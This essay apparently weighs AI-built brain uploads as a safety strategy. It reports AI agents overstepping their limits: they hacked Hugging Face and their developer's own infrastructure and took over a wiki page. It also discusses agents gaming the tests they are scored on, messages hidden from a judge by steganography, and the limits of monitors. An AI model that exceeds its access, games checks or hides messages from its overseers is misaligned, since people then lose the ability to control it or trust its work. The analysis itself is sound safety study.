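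The danger could arise before AI research is fully automated. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. Critics of uploading have sometimes made the same mistake by picturing a single machine that rewrites itself. Several thousand researchers with very capable AI assistants might produce a dangerous AI just as surely, though more slowly.

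### How much an uploading project would add

AI already helps with AI research, and any general AI good enough to carry out uploads could do so too. Asking whether an uploading AI has this ability is therefore now less informative than asking how much danger the project would add to what would exist without it. That added danger depends heavily on what everyone else is doing.

In an open race, the task might add little danger. A project that used an existing model to analyse brain tissue would not create a new ability, since the model's makers would already be using it, or something stronger, to build the next one. But in that case the uploads would probably arrive too late. The memo allows 7 to 20 months for an upload once general AI is available. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, developers elsewhere would in that time make progress that used to take 14 to 40 months.

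A moratorium would allow time for the first uploads, but it would also change how dangerous the AI doing the work is compared with other systems. If governments have stopped developers from building anything stronger, an AI with permission to run a large research project may be one of the most dangerous still operating. Nearly all the risk of somebody using it to build a successor would come from the exception made for uploading. The exception would also be the source of the risk if present models aren't good enough at neuroscience and somebody trains a better one for uploading, because the moratorium would otherwise forbid that training.

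Inspectors would have to watch the computers as well as the AI, because an uploading project's computers could easily be put to another use whenever the neuroscientists had to wait for their cells. This happened on a small scale at OpenAI in August, when the company tightened security around Astra, its most capable model, and researchers switched to other work. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but the number assigned to similar experiments on other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

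### Whether capable AI keeps to its task

All of this assumes that the AI at least stays within the project. Events in 2026 gave strong reasons not to take that for granted.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. When OpenAI discovered this in July, it temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

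In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence of at least one further case, in which a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and the company had not disclosed it. By then OpenAI had also confined Astra to more secure research environments as a precaution, because preliminary evidence suggested that the model's hacking abilities might be critical by the company's own standard.

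The break-ins weaken the reply that an AI able to improve itself could still be denied the access it would need. That reply depends on keeping the AI away from its own code and from large computers, and OpenAI's agents got into both another company's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An uploading project run by neuroscientists would probably have less experience containing AI than OpenAI has. It could ask a more experienced company to run the AI, but that company would then have the means and the motive to use the AI for its own research.

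On the other hand, it is unclear how often an AI would exceed its authority while aligning images of brain slices. The break-ins also do not show that the agents had any long-term plan, let alone a plan to improve themselves.

Monitoring gives a rough idea of how common trouble is in ordinary research. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, a monitoring program there checks every action before it happens. It examined over a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. A second system reviews completed actions and flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic checks, of which people see only the 50 or so most urgent.

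Some of the blocked actions were presumably harmless, and nobody can count the harmful ones the monitor let through. In uploading, a monitor that can recognise an attempt to reach a forbidden computer would have much more trouble recognising a slightly wrong value in the rule for how a synapse weakens, because entering values for such rules would be the AI's normal work.

### Useful research under supervision

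The best evidence for relying on capable AI comes from cases where people set the problem and checked the result. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People would face a similar question if they had to supervise an AI more capable than themselves.

The experiment measured progress in closing the gap between the score of the weak supervisor alone and the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They came up with the hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves.

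However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. So the agents may partly have found methods that suited the test. This is still a considerable achievement in a field where good ideas are scarce, and it supports davidad's human-led version of the proposal.

Anthropic has also tested models' judgement. Its researchers selected 129 moments from records of work with Claude where a person had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 64 percent of the time.

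This result bears on Sandberg's worry that an AI might be unable to notice what a whole approach has left out. It suggests that AI can now sometimes spot a wrong turn that an expert has missed, though the researchers deliberately chose moments where the expert did badly. On 127 other moments, where the person had made a good choice, the models' suggestions beat that choice only about 20 percent of the time. A project that always followed the AI's advice would therefore have given up many good decisions to fix the bad ones.

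### From software to a year of biology

Both the failures and the successes come from work unlike an uploading project. Nearly all of it involved software, where an agent can try something, see a score and try again within minutes or hours. An uploading team that changed its functional model might have to wait several weeks for another mouse before it could tell whether the change was right. Claude's improvement on the code-speed test is therefore weak evidence of how well it would choose between two experiments that each take a month.

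An upload would also be a much longer project than the tasks AI does now. OpenAI's research intern handles tasks that would take a person a few days, and people still have to step in during many shorter ones. An upload would require a long series of such tasks, each relying on the ones before, and somebody would have to notice when an early mistake had spread into later work. Anthropic has found that its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and checking a model of a brain is harder than checking code.

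Physical work is easier to supervise. An agent on a network can take thousands of actions before anyone looks, whereas neuroscience requires ordering chemicals, booking a microscope and putting tissue under it, and a person can ask why at each step. The memo's fastest schedules would remove many of these pauses by having robots do the laboratory work, so a cautious project would have to accept a slower schedule.

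One risk from the supervision experiment could apply more directly to uploading. The experiment's agents may have found methods that suited the test, and an uploading AI judged by whether its emulations pass certain tests may likewise learn to pass them without emulating the brain accurately. Its users would have to design the tests to guard against this and keep some of them inaccessible to the AI.

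## Checking that an emulation is faithful to the person

Suppose the volunteer's upload is running. Scanning has destroyed her brain, so nobody can compare the two, but the people who ordered the upload still have to decide whether to rely on the upload. Tests of individual parts can miss a mistake that affects the whole emulation, but testing all of it together means experimenting on someone who may be a person.

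### What "faithful" means

On Arbital, Yudkowsky states the problem in general terms. Let D be a physical process that would produce valuable and trustworthy information if it ran for long enough. Here D is the volunteer, thinking for many years in suitable surroundings. S_D is a simulation of D that runs faster. It is adequate if people lose almost nothing by using it in place of D, whatever they wanted D for. If V(X) is the expected value of relying on X, the requirement is

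V(S_D) ≥ V(D) − ε

where ε (epsilon) is a loss small enough to accept.

This standard is stricter than it looks, because an expected value counts rare disasters in proportion to their size. Suppose the volunteer's advice is worth 100 units and a cruel upload would do 100,000 units of harm. A method that produces a perfect upload 999 times in 1,000 and a cruel one the remaining time has an expected value slightly below zero.

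An upload can meet the requirement without doing exactly what the volunteer would have done. The brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until two runs look nothing alike. Even a second copy of her living brain, with a few molecules slightly warmer, would soon be thinking different thoughts. A simulation also has to leave out detail to run at a useful speed. So some differences are unavoidable, and somebody has to decide which ones to allow. It doesn't matter if the upload chooses a different lunch, but it matters very much if, in Yudkowsky's example, a slight error in the AI's model of serotonin, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, turns her into a psychopath.

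He hoped that "faithful" would be easier to define than "adequate", much as "low impact" might be easier to define than "low bad impact". Requiring a faithful simulation would rule out the serotonin error, along with many differences that nobody would mind, but would not require tracking individual particles.

The definition still depends on human values, though. Requiring the emulation to preserve what the brain computes doesn't specify which computation matters, because a brain can be said to compute many things, including whether the number of synapse activations so far is odd or even. No simulation of a chaotic brain would get this right for long, and nobody would care. People want to preserve some other computation, and the AI can't tell which one by looking at the neurons.

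Whether an emulation is faithful enough may also depend on who is judging it. A safety project could accept an upload who had lost all memory of her schooldays, but the volunteer might not regard that upload as herself. Jeffrey Brown told the McGovern Institute that he worries people could hurt themselves by giving up their health or agency for a digital model that is not really "them".

### Errors that point the same way

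Under one compromise, the AI is allowed to model small circuits but never a whole brain. People would then trust the whole emulation because every part had passed its test, but this reasoning fails if the parts share an error.

Suppose an emulation gets the strength of each of a neuron's 10,000 equal synapses wrong by 1 percent. If the errors are independent, with some too high and others too low, they mostly cancel. The typical error in the total is then 1 percent of one synapse times the square root of 10,000, which equals one synapse, or 0.01 percent of the total. If the errors all point the same way, the total is off by 1 percent, a hundred times as much. A test that allows each synapse an error of 2 percent would pass the emulation in both cases.

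A 1 percent error in excitation can have a large effect because excitation and inhibition nearly cancel in many neurons. If a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition, the difference is 5. Raising the excitation by 1 percent makes the difference 6, a 20 percent increase. When every neuron in a region has the same error, each one also receives distorted signals from its neighbours.

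Yudkowsky gives a more extreme case. Adding a single phonon, the smallest unit of vibration, to a simulated neuron changes it less than ordinary heat does, so any sensible test would ignore the change. But if such changes across the brain all push some larger function in the same direction, the effect could be significant.

Testers can catch the simplest shared errors by averaging. If they compare the 10,000 emulated synapses with real ones, the average error will be about 0.01 percent in the first neuron and 1 percent in the second. But they have to average over the right group, and there are too many possible groups to check them all. An error might affect only synapses that use serotonin, or strengthen some connections and weaken others in a pattern that matters to one circuit. Averaging also fails if the test has the same error as the emulation. If a stain makes every synapse look 1 percent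 stronger than it is, testers won't detect the error by comparing a model built from stained tissue with other tissue stained the same way.

Tests of a whole nervous system are more likely to reveal a shared error, because the error's effects accumulate. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend comparing the model's activity with recordings not used to build it, and connecting the model to a simulated or robotic body to compare its behaviour with the animal's.

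The behaviour tested has to include learning. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, one participant suggested testing whether an uploaded worm remembers feeding patterns it learned before the upload. A commenter there pointed out that worms store some of what they learn in the chemistry inside their neurons. Resetting a worm's preferred temperature takes several hours and requires new proteins. An emulation that copied only synapses and membranes might crawl perfectly and still fail to learn to prefer a new temperature.

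Neither kind of test is easy to do for the volunteer's emulation. Nobody can record individual neurons in more than a small part of a living human brain, and testing behaviour means running the emulation.

### A judge to compare the two

In comments on Arbital, Christiano proposed that an emulation should be hard to tell from the original by inputs and outputs alone, a standard that doesn't require anyone to list the important differences. To define how hard, he would use two equally capable systems, one to build the emulation and one to judge it. The judge would see some records of the volunteer and some of the emulation, and guess which were which. If it did no better than chance, the emulation would pass. Developers have trained image generators in a similar way, with one network producing pictures and another trying to spot the fakes.

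Chaos doesn't undermine this test, because the judge looks for differences in kind and doesn't expect the emulation to match the person moment by moment. Christiano thought a powerful judge would probably learn to detect any really important difference. Yudkowsky warned against counting on that before anyone had made it work, but he was more hopeful than usual. He called the approach promising and said the problem might have a "tractable core".

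A judge that tries to tell an emulation from the original brain might always succeed, because a simulation fast enough to be useful will differ from a brain in ways that have nothing to do with the person. For example, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes an emulation that updates its neurons every tenth of a millisecond. A clever judge might notice that every signal falls on one of those ticks. It would then recognise a perfect upload as easily as a psychopathic one, and its score couldn't be used to tell the two apart.

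Yudkowsky thought this could probably be fixed. Christiano noted that the problem disappears if the simulation outputs a single bit, such as a yes or a no, because that leaves no room for irrelevant clues. The testers could likewise round off the timing before showing the judge anything. But they would then have to decide which details don't matter, and the judge was supposed to spare them that decision. They could also check whether the emulation differs from the volunteer more than she differed from herself on different days. That would require many recordings from before the scan, because she can't supply any more afterwards.

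The judge might also miss something serious. Christiano's example was a message hidden by steganography, which conceals information inside something that looks ordinary. A builder could adjust the random-looking part of an upload's behaviour so that it carried a coded message. Without the key, even an equally capable judge would see only noise, yet an upload who transmits somebody else's messages is not a faithful copy. Christiano considered also giving the judge intermediate results from the model, or measurements of the simulated brain, but doubted this would help much.

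Accidental flaws can also go undetected. An upload might behave normally in every recorded situation but become violent only under a kind of stress the volunteer never experienced, and no comparison with her past would reveal this.

### When the AI that built the emulation supplies the tests

The AI that made the upload is a poor choice to judge whether it is faithful, even if the AI is honest and even though it knows more about the person's brain than anyone else. If it has wrongly concluded that a certain protein doesn't matter, it will leave that protein out of both the model and the tests.

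Yudkowsky also worried about defining a faithful simulation as one with no differences that the AI knows about. An AI can meet that standard by removing the differences or by never finding them. If training rewards it for emulations with no known faults, it may, even without intending to deceive, learn to look where it seldom finds any.

The users can make the tests more independent by having a different AI look for faults and rewarding it for each one it finds. This helps less if both systems learned neuroscience from the same literature, because they may then miss the same faults. The users can also plant faults, for example by secretly changing one rule of plasticity in an emulated mouse by 5 percent, and see whether the tests detect them. If the tests catch 45 out of 50 planted faults, they are probably good at catching faults that somebody could think of, but not necessarily others.

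Before the scan, the users and the volunteer can prepare questions about things that appear in no existing record, such as what a childhood friend once whispered to her. She writes down the answers and keeps them where no AI can read them. If a guesser would get each answer right one time in ten, the chance of guessing 20 in a row is one in 10²⁰. Passing the test would show that the upload's memories survived the scan. It is much harder for the volunteer to write down in advance how she would behave if given great power.

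Asking the upload whether she is the same person is a weaker test. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, one respondent noted that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would go on expressing that enthusiasm. The volunteer presumably believed in the project, so her upload should say that it worked. A chatbot trained on her letters would say the same, so the answer would be informative only if the upload denied being her.

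### What testing whole people would involve

Testing the upload as a whole person could reveal flaws that tests on individual circuits miss. Yudkowsky suggested that a limited AI could approve every circuit even though small differences added up to an 80 percent chance of schizophrenia. To detect this, the AI might have to run thousands of simulated people and compare them with thousands of real brains.

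If simulated people are conscious, running them for this purpose could harm them, which Bostrom calls mindcrime. Even a faulty simulation of the volunteer, one who believes she is someone else or is merely confused and frightened, may be a person. An AI could also try many versions of one brain, so the number of victims isn't limited by the number of people alive.

Arbital gives the example of an AI that observes millions of hypothetical brains for ten seconds each, which could amount to creating millions of people and killing them ten seconds later. The cost wouldn't necessarily prevent this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation would need about 20,000 data-centre AI processors, at roughly $40,000 an hour. At human speed, a million ten-second runs would take about 2,800 hours and cost $110 million, which is little compared with the billions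 the scan would cost.

Ordinary safety testing would need many runs too. If an upload behaves well in *n* independent trials, the testers can be 95 percent confident that she would fail in fewer than about 3/*n* of similar situations. To get that failure rate below one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial lasted ten minutes and ran at human speed, the testing would take 5,000 hours and cost $200 million. The trials would have to resemble the situations that matter, such as a chance to seize power, so the testers would have to persuade her each time that the chance was real. After each trial, they would restore her to her saved state, and she would lose those ten minutes.

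The project could reduce the number of runs by using mice to find general mistakes first, though mice can suffer too. It could also let the AI decide which of its models were people and avoid those. But deciding might itself require detailed models of people, in which case the AI would do the harm before it knew which models to avoid.

### How the tests would treat her

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe what thorough testing and correction could be like for the mind being tested. In their story, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma in 2080. She is a composite of thousands of volunteers, so she is at first too incoherent to have beliefs. Engineers adjust her for the equivalent of several million years, until her mind resembles dreaming or psychosis, and then for another million or so before she thinks clearly.

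At that point the safety tests begin. OpenMind deceives Emma into thinking she has escaped, then checks whether she copies herself or attacks her enemies. If she does, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. This stage takes about 10 million years of subjective time. Afterwards, many copies of her undergo a further 10 billion years of tests as a group.

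Bradley and Saad find ten ways in which this treatment plausibly wrongs her:

- creating her for the company's purposes
- destroying many of her versions
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her thoughts without her consent
- exploiting her work
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- giving her no say in the rules she lives under

They add that an unfamiliar mind might suffer in ways people can't imagine, so a developer who dealt with all ten wrongs could still cause harm. They argue that anyone who wants to make such a mind safe has to avoid or justify each of these wrongs, and that the obvious fixes are inadequate. They don't claim that Emma's case is typical or that ethical testing is impossible.

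Saving old versions instead of deleting them avoids some destruction but leaves more and more people in storage, and somebody has to decide what eventually happens to them. Giving a later version a happy life does nothing for the earlier ones. Even within one life, a benefit doesn't cancel a wrong. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that you can't excuse stealing from a colleague by saying you once supported her pay rise.

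Unlike Emma, who could not consent to the process that made her able to consent, the volunteer existed before the tests and could agree to them. She could even agree to be deceived, as people sometimes do in psychology experiments. But nobody could tell her what it would be like to be a faulty emulation, so her consent would not be fully informed. She also couldn't withdraw once the deception began, because she wouldn't know she was in a test. And if the testers made a thousand copies of her, it is doubtful that her consent would bind them all.

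A project's leaders would probably reply that the alternative is much worse, especially if they believed the uploads might prevent human extinction. Bradley and Saad distrust this kind of reasoning because people have committed many atrocities against outsiders for the sake of their own group. They also criticise the argument that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, since the race exists partly because every competitor reasons that way. A moratorium on stronger AI would further weaken that excuse by making the project less urgent. The extinction argument would remain, and its strength would depend on how likely the uploads were to help.

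Emulations might not be conscious at all. Some philosophers hold that consciousness requires biology, and it is hard to see how an experiment could prove them wrong. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to give at least a 50 percent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They think it is unreasonable, on present evidence, to give less than a 1 percent chance that she has interests comparable to a person's. They argue that even a 1 percent chance is enough to require a justification, because no one accepts nearly that much risk from an airline or a soft drink maker.

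Testing becomes ethically harder as emulations become more accurate. Researchers can freely test an emulation too crude to be a person, but they would learn little about the volunteer from it. An emulation accurate enough to be worth testing is probably owed the same protection as the volunteer was.

### Parts that work without being human

No team will measure everything, so teams will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Lisa Thiergart suggested that researchers scan only some of the tissue, let an AI fill in the rest, and check whether the result is statistically indistinguishable from recordings of living tissue. This could show how much tissue they need to scan. She noted that the method might still miss something important that left no trace in the recordings.

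By 2026, critics objected more broadly to filling gaps this way, because finding a component that does a job is much easier than finding the one the brain uses. Training rewards a component for doing its job, but the case for trusting an upload depends on the upload being human. For example, an emulation might behave exactly like the volunteer for thirty seconds at a time but learn by a rule that engineers trained to be as effective as human learning. It would pass short tests and might do excellent work, but over the following weeks it would form new ideas in a way that no human does and gradually stop being a copy of her.

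Work on flies offers some evidence on both sides. In the model of the fly's visual system, training seems to have found values close to the fly's own, since the model's predictions agreed with independent data. But someone who saw only how the virtual fly with a worm's wiring walked would have had no reason to suspect the wiring.

Much depends on what the training is allowed to change. If it sets only how quickly a known kind of synapse responds, the value may be wrong but the result is still recognisably a synapse, whereas a trained rule for how synapses change over days could be almost anything. Unfortunately, that rule is what a team is most likely to be missing, because researchers can't watch a synapse change without destroying it.

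### An upload who changes slowly

A wrong rule for plasticity may be hard to notice even if nobody trained it. The brain seems to tolerate damage to its moment-to-moment signalling, since people who lose a good deal of tissue can often still think and speak. It is more sensitive to changes in how it learns. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, for example, interfere with forming memories in people who otherwise seem fairly normal. An upload with slightly wrong rules would be coherent and recognisable but would learn, feel and control her emotions differently. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says it is quite possible that uploading a person would produce "someone who is effectively drunk or insane".

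The comparison with a drug may be too reassuring. A drug acts on a living brain, which can only enter states that its biology allows. An emulation that runs on the wrong rules could enter states that no brain has ever been in, and nobody would know how to recognise them.

Most present models would not reveal the problem, because they hold the strength of every synapse fixed. Testers have to wait for slow changes to appear in the volunteer's upload. At five times human speed, one subjective year takes about ten weeks and costs about $70 million, and ten subjective years take two calendar years. Running more copies doesn't shorten the wait, but it helps identify the cause of a change. If many copies with different experiences all grow colder or more suspicious, the cause is more likely to be the emulation than anything that happened to one of them.

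Testers also need to know how much the volunteer would have changed even if the emulation were faithful. Anyone who woke up inside a computer and found people testing her might grow suspicious. The testers have no living original to use as a control, and no one else has been in the same position.

### Deduction from structure, and telling real from fake

Davidad answered some of these worries in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* by distinguishing two ways of predicting what a brain will do. One is to train a network on the brain's activity, but the network can only generalise from the cases it has seen. The other is to scan the structure that causes the activity. If the scan captures everything relevant, the emulation's behaviour can be deduced from that structure, and the biases of any learned components make no difference.

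Copying a person's brain, rather than their recorded behavior, is like copying a calculator's circuits instead of collecting its past answers. The circuits can work out a sum that nobody has ever entered, while someone with only the past answers must guess at the pattern.

This is a good reason to prefer an emulation to an imitation, but it depends on the scan being complete and the functional model being right. In davidad's plan, the functional model is itself a generalisation from samples of living tissue. This generalisation may be safer, because researchers can test it on many neurons without running an emulation of anyone, but the tests could still miss an error shared across neurons or a process that takes weeks.

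Sandberg asked whether a project would produce human-like systems or "humanish" ones, which look and behave like people but work differently. He thought that copying the brain's structure gives good reason to expect human-like systems. He also expected experiments to settle the question fairly easily, because researchers could check whether the causes of an emulation's responses resemble those in a biological brain. If an upload seems frightened, for instance, they could see whether the circuits involved in human fear are active, and whether quieting them calms the upload.

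Sandberg guessed that a principle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett applies here: the simplest way to fake many things is to be them. Language models are an awkward case for it, since they produce very human conversation without anything like a human brain. Sandberg thought that a few more years of learning to tell when language models only appear to understand would be very useful, and perhaps essential, for designing the tests.

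Checking causes rather than behaviour would have exposed the fly with a worm's wiring, and it might catch an inhuman learning rule before the rule changed anyone. But the testers need to know what the normal causes are. They know part of what causes fear, but very little about the slow processes by which a person changes her mind about something important. A project that had hoped to copy a brain without understanding it would have to understand those processes to check the copy.

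## Handing over from the AI to the first uploads

Suppose the volunteer's upload passes every test and really is faithful to her. The project's leaders then have to decide what the upload and the AI should each do next. They could give the upload some of the AI's work and keep the decisions for themselves, or they could also give her authority over the AI. Most of what supporters hope for requires only that she do the work. But once she understood the work better than her supervisors did, they would find it hard to overrule her.

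### What the uploads could take over

The uploads could give the AI orders and check its plans, as its human users did. If they then made a more sophisticated AI, as Salamon suggested, the first one could stay on as their assistant. If the uploads ran faster than people, they could check more of the AI's decisions, which would partly answer Christiano's complaint that an AI becomes useless if it has to keep consulting someone. But the AI would have to stay obedient for as long as they used it, and its knowledge of its new supervisors, down to individual neurons, would help it manipulate them.

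Alternatively, the uploads could replace the AI in making further uploads. Its users would shut it down once the first few were running, and the uploads and human staff would scan the next volunteers. The AI would have to leave them a method they could follow without it. If nobody could interpret the AI's functional model, they could repeat the procedure but not correct it when a brain was unusual. Any flaw in the AI's software would go into every later upload. A volunteer chosen for her character might know nothing about microscopes, so she would have to learn the job or wait for the project to upload some neuroscientists.

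In the version closest to Yudkowsky's pivotal act, the uploads study how to build safe AI while the AI that uploaded them stays off. Shutting it down should be easy if it is task-directed. People would still have to keep the computers running, and the uploads would have to be able to learn. If an upload began behaving oddly after ten subjective years, the system that best understood the emulation would be off, and the leaders would be tempted to switch it back on. The uploads would also eventually have to test their ideas on real AI, unless they could solve the whole problem on paper.

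### Why a faithful upload might not stay safe

A faithful upload begins with the volunteer's character. How she behaves afterwards also depends on her circumstances, and nobody has ever lived in hers.

The first upload might be very lonely if she ran at a thousand times human speed. A five-minute call with her sister would feel to her like about three and a half days. She could pause herself while her sister talked, but then she would lose the extra thinking time she was sped up to gain. A participant in one online discussion thought a small group of uploads would be company enough, because people once lived in small bands. Running ten uploads should also cost about the same as running one of them ten times faster. A small group seems a reasonable answer for the first few years the uploads experience, but small bands can't show whether it would be enough for a thousand years, because no group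 of people has lived together that long.

Speed also makes political trouble more frequent. Bostrom and Shulman point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that wars and revolutions might keep happening at their usual intervals in digital time. Anyone with a normal human lifespan would then have to survive an implausible number of them. If uploads ran at a thousand times human speed, a revolution every fifty subjective years would mean one every 18 calendar days. At five times human speed, it would mean one every ten calendar years.

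The first uploads could also become dangerously powerful. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that even one upload, copied many times and run on fast hardware, could become a population that humanity couldn't keep up with. In an online discussion of uploading, one participant argued that people are fairly safe from one another today partly because nobody is vastly more powerful than everyone else. Even the nicest person, they added, could destroy everyone by accident if given vastly superhuman abilities and millions of subjective years to use them, perhaps with a physics experiment. Another participant replied that someone that capable would be much better at foreseeing accidents.

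The risk of such an accident grows with time. If an upload had a one in a million chance of causing one each subjective year, the chance would be about 0.1 percent over the thousand years in the usual proposal and 63 percent over a million years. So the argument is much stronger against leaving uploads in charge indefinitely than against giving them one long job.

Copies of one person could also work together in ways that no human group can. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related emulations whose members would willingly die for the group's aims. Such a group could make full use of the restarts that Salamon described, running a fresh copy at peak productivity for each short task. In a competitive market, where wages fall to the cost of the hardware, even a modest advantage could drive out emulations who want to go on living.

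Shulman also imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would have strong reason not to attack. A group that replaces its members daily could treat the loss as routine and refill the computers it captured with new copies. This could happen even if the volunteer had not become cruel, as long as she or whoever controlled her copies came to see them as replaceable.

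An upload's values might also change gradually. People's values shift over a few decades, and nobody has lived much beyond 120 years, so we don't know how far they would shift over a much longer life. One supporter of uploading thinks this is nothing to worry about, since older generations always disapprove of younger ones. But a society changes its values through arguments among millions of people, and a few uploads might have only one another to argue with.

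*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) suggests that a superintelligent machine might decide its fondness for humans is irrational and try to get rid of it, as intelligent people do with their biases. This argument is less convincing for an uploaded person, because few people who examine their affections decide to get rid of them. However, after eight hundred years among other uploads, she might not feel much affection for people she had never met.

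### Self-improvement in a human mind

Uploads could also change themselves on purpose, and some supporters want them to. MIRI's leaders hoped that smarter people would solve AI safety. That would take more than a faithful copy, because a copy is no smarter than the original.

Brains are probably hard to improve. Salamon compared them to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part disturbs others. Shulman described how people might still improve them by trial and error. Experimenters would make thousands or millions of copies of an emulation and teach each one differently, or alter its software to imitate a drug, surgery or a genetic change. They would use the best performers as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. Shulman expected most alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive.

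Hanson doubts that this would achieve much, because random changes usually damage a brain and nobody knows which deliberate ones would help. Others reply that brains are surprisingly resilient, since some people function well after losing a hemisphere. But surviving damage doesn't show that random changes would improve a brain. This resilience also evolved to cope with injury and ageing, so it may not protect against edits that no living brain could undergo.

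If the experiments worked, each more able generation could design the next, which is the kind of self-improvement people fear from AI. Selecting for performance wouldn't show whether the upload was still kind. If each change had a 1 percent chance of damaging her values in a way nobody noticed, the chance that at least one of 70 changes had done so would be about 50 percent. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may not foresee the drawbacks of altering their own motives, and that the new motives may make them unwilling to change back.

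The method would also select for the wrong people. An upload horrified by creating and deleting damaged copies of herself would refuse to use it, so the uploads who became smartest would be those who didn't mind.

Supporters hope that an improved upload would soon be smart enough to work out how to keep improving herself without further damage to her values. Alternatively, she could stop when she was only somewhat smarter than any human and go back to studying AI. Either way, she would have to get through the early rounds of improvement unharmed, and everyone else with the technology would have to be equally patient.

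### Choosing somebody to upload

The project would want to choose the volunteer carefully, since so much depends on who she is. But scanning kills her, so the leaders can choose only among people willing to die for an untested procedure. Those people may be unusually tolerant of risk, which is a bad quality in somebody who will decide whether an experiment on AI is safe.

Some volunteers would not think of being uploaded as dying. Most of the people surveyed in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* thought that an emulation could mostly or fully count as revival. Philosophers are more divided. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned toward thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the opposite. Volunteers who expect to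 survive have another reason to hesitate, because they would be handing themselves over to whoever controls the computer.

The project could avoid killing anyone by using the brains of people who had arranged to have them preserved after death. It would then be choosing from a small group of enthusiasts, and it couldn't interview them. But at present, people who are enthusiastic about uploading also tend to worry about AI safety, which counts in their favor.

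Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, give the fullest account of how to choose the first person to upload. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who has been happy for a long time, cares about other people's welfare and has little interest in power. They would exclude people with brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. The project would advertise worldwide and give applicants long, tedious questionnaires to discourage anyone who wasn't serious. Finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. This would let the researchers observe the finalists' everyday behaviour and give the finalists time to change their minds.

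Most of this is sensible, but some of the criteria conflict. Feygin and colleagues would bar the project's own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. They would also prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers, but a project set up to make AI safe would probably already employ many of the best candidates.

They also look for someone passive who avoids conflict, but such a person might not refuse an order that she ought to refuse. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that an unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented. A better candidate might be someone stubborn who had turned down power before, though that power would have been nothing like an upload's.

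Feygin and colleagues mostly assume that the volunteer survives the scan, so much of their plan concerns supporting her for life once others can read her memories. If the scan kills her, that support should go to her family and friends, because her memories also include their secrets. Feygin and colleagues also ask whether an upload would have to honor a contract that she remembers signing but that only her original signed. If the upload decided after a year that the work was pointless, the project's leaders would have to let her stop, force her to continue or switch her off. They might react badly to her refusal after spending billions of dollars on her.

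### Shulman's plan for emulations nobody trusts

The discussion so far has assumed that the upload is faithful. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers what to do if the first useful emulations are not. He would find it reassuring if the first emulations in wide use were mentally stable, loyal and humane. But because the technology will probably improve in steps, people may first be able to make emulations that are productive but unstable or inhuman. His example is an emulation that is something like an amnesiac with brain damage, and that engineers have gradually altered, often in novel ways, to make it work better.

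A company or state that waited for better emulations would risk losing an enormous advantage to rivals who didn't. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that somebody will use untrustworthy emulations widely. Shulman therefore asks whether using them to help develop trustworthy ones could shorten the wait.

Shulman says that good emulations on hardware a hundred times faster could do a human development team's work about a hundred times faster, apart from delays caused by other programs. People would need to supervise untrusted emulations in case they escaped or sabotaged the project. He acknowledges that supervision would restrict what the emulations could do and that work would often have to wait for a person, but argues that they could still speed up research a great deal.

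By Amdahl's law, if emulations did 95 percent of the work a hundred times faster and people did the remaining 5 percent at ordinary speed, the project would go about 17 times faster. That is still a large gain, but it would be worth having only if the people's 5 percent were enough to catch sabotage, and a team racing a rival would be under pressure to check less.

Shulman (2010) explains how copying and resetting could help people trust an emulation. Every copy starts with the motives and loyalties of the saved version, so testers could put some copies through staged situations, observe their software directly, and use what they learned to judge the rest. To keep experience from changing a working copy, they would delete it after a limited time and start another from the saved version.

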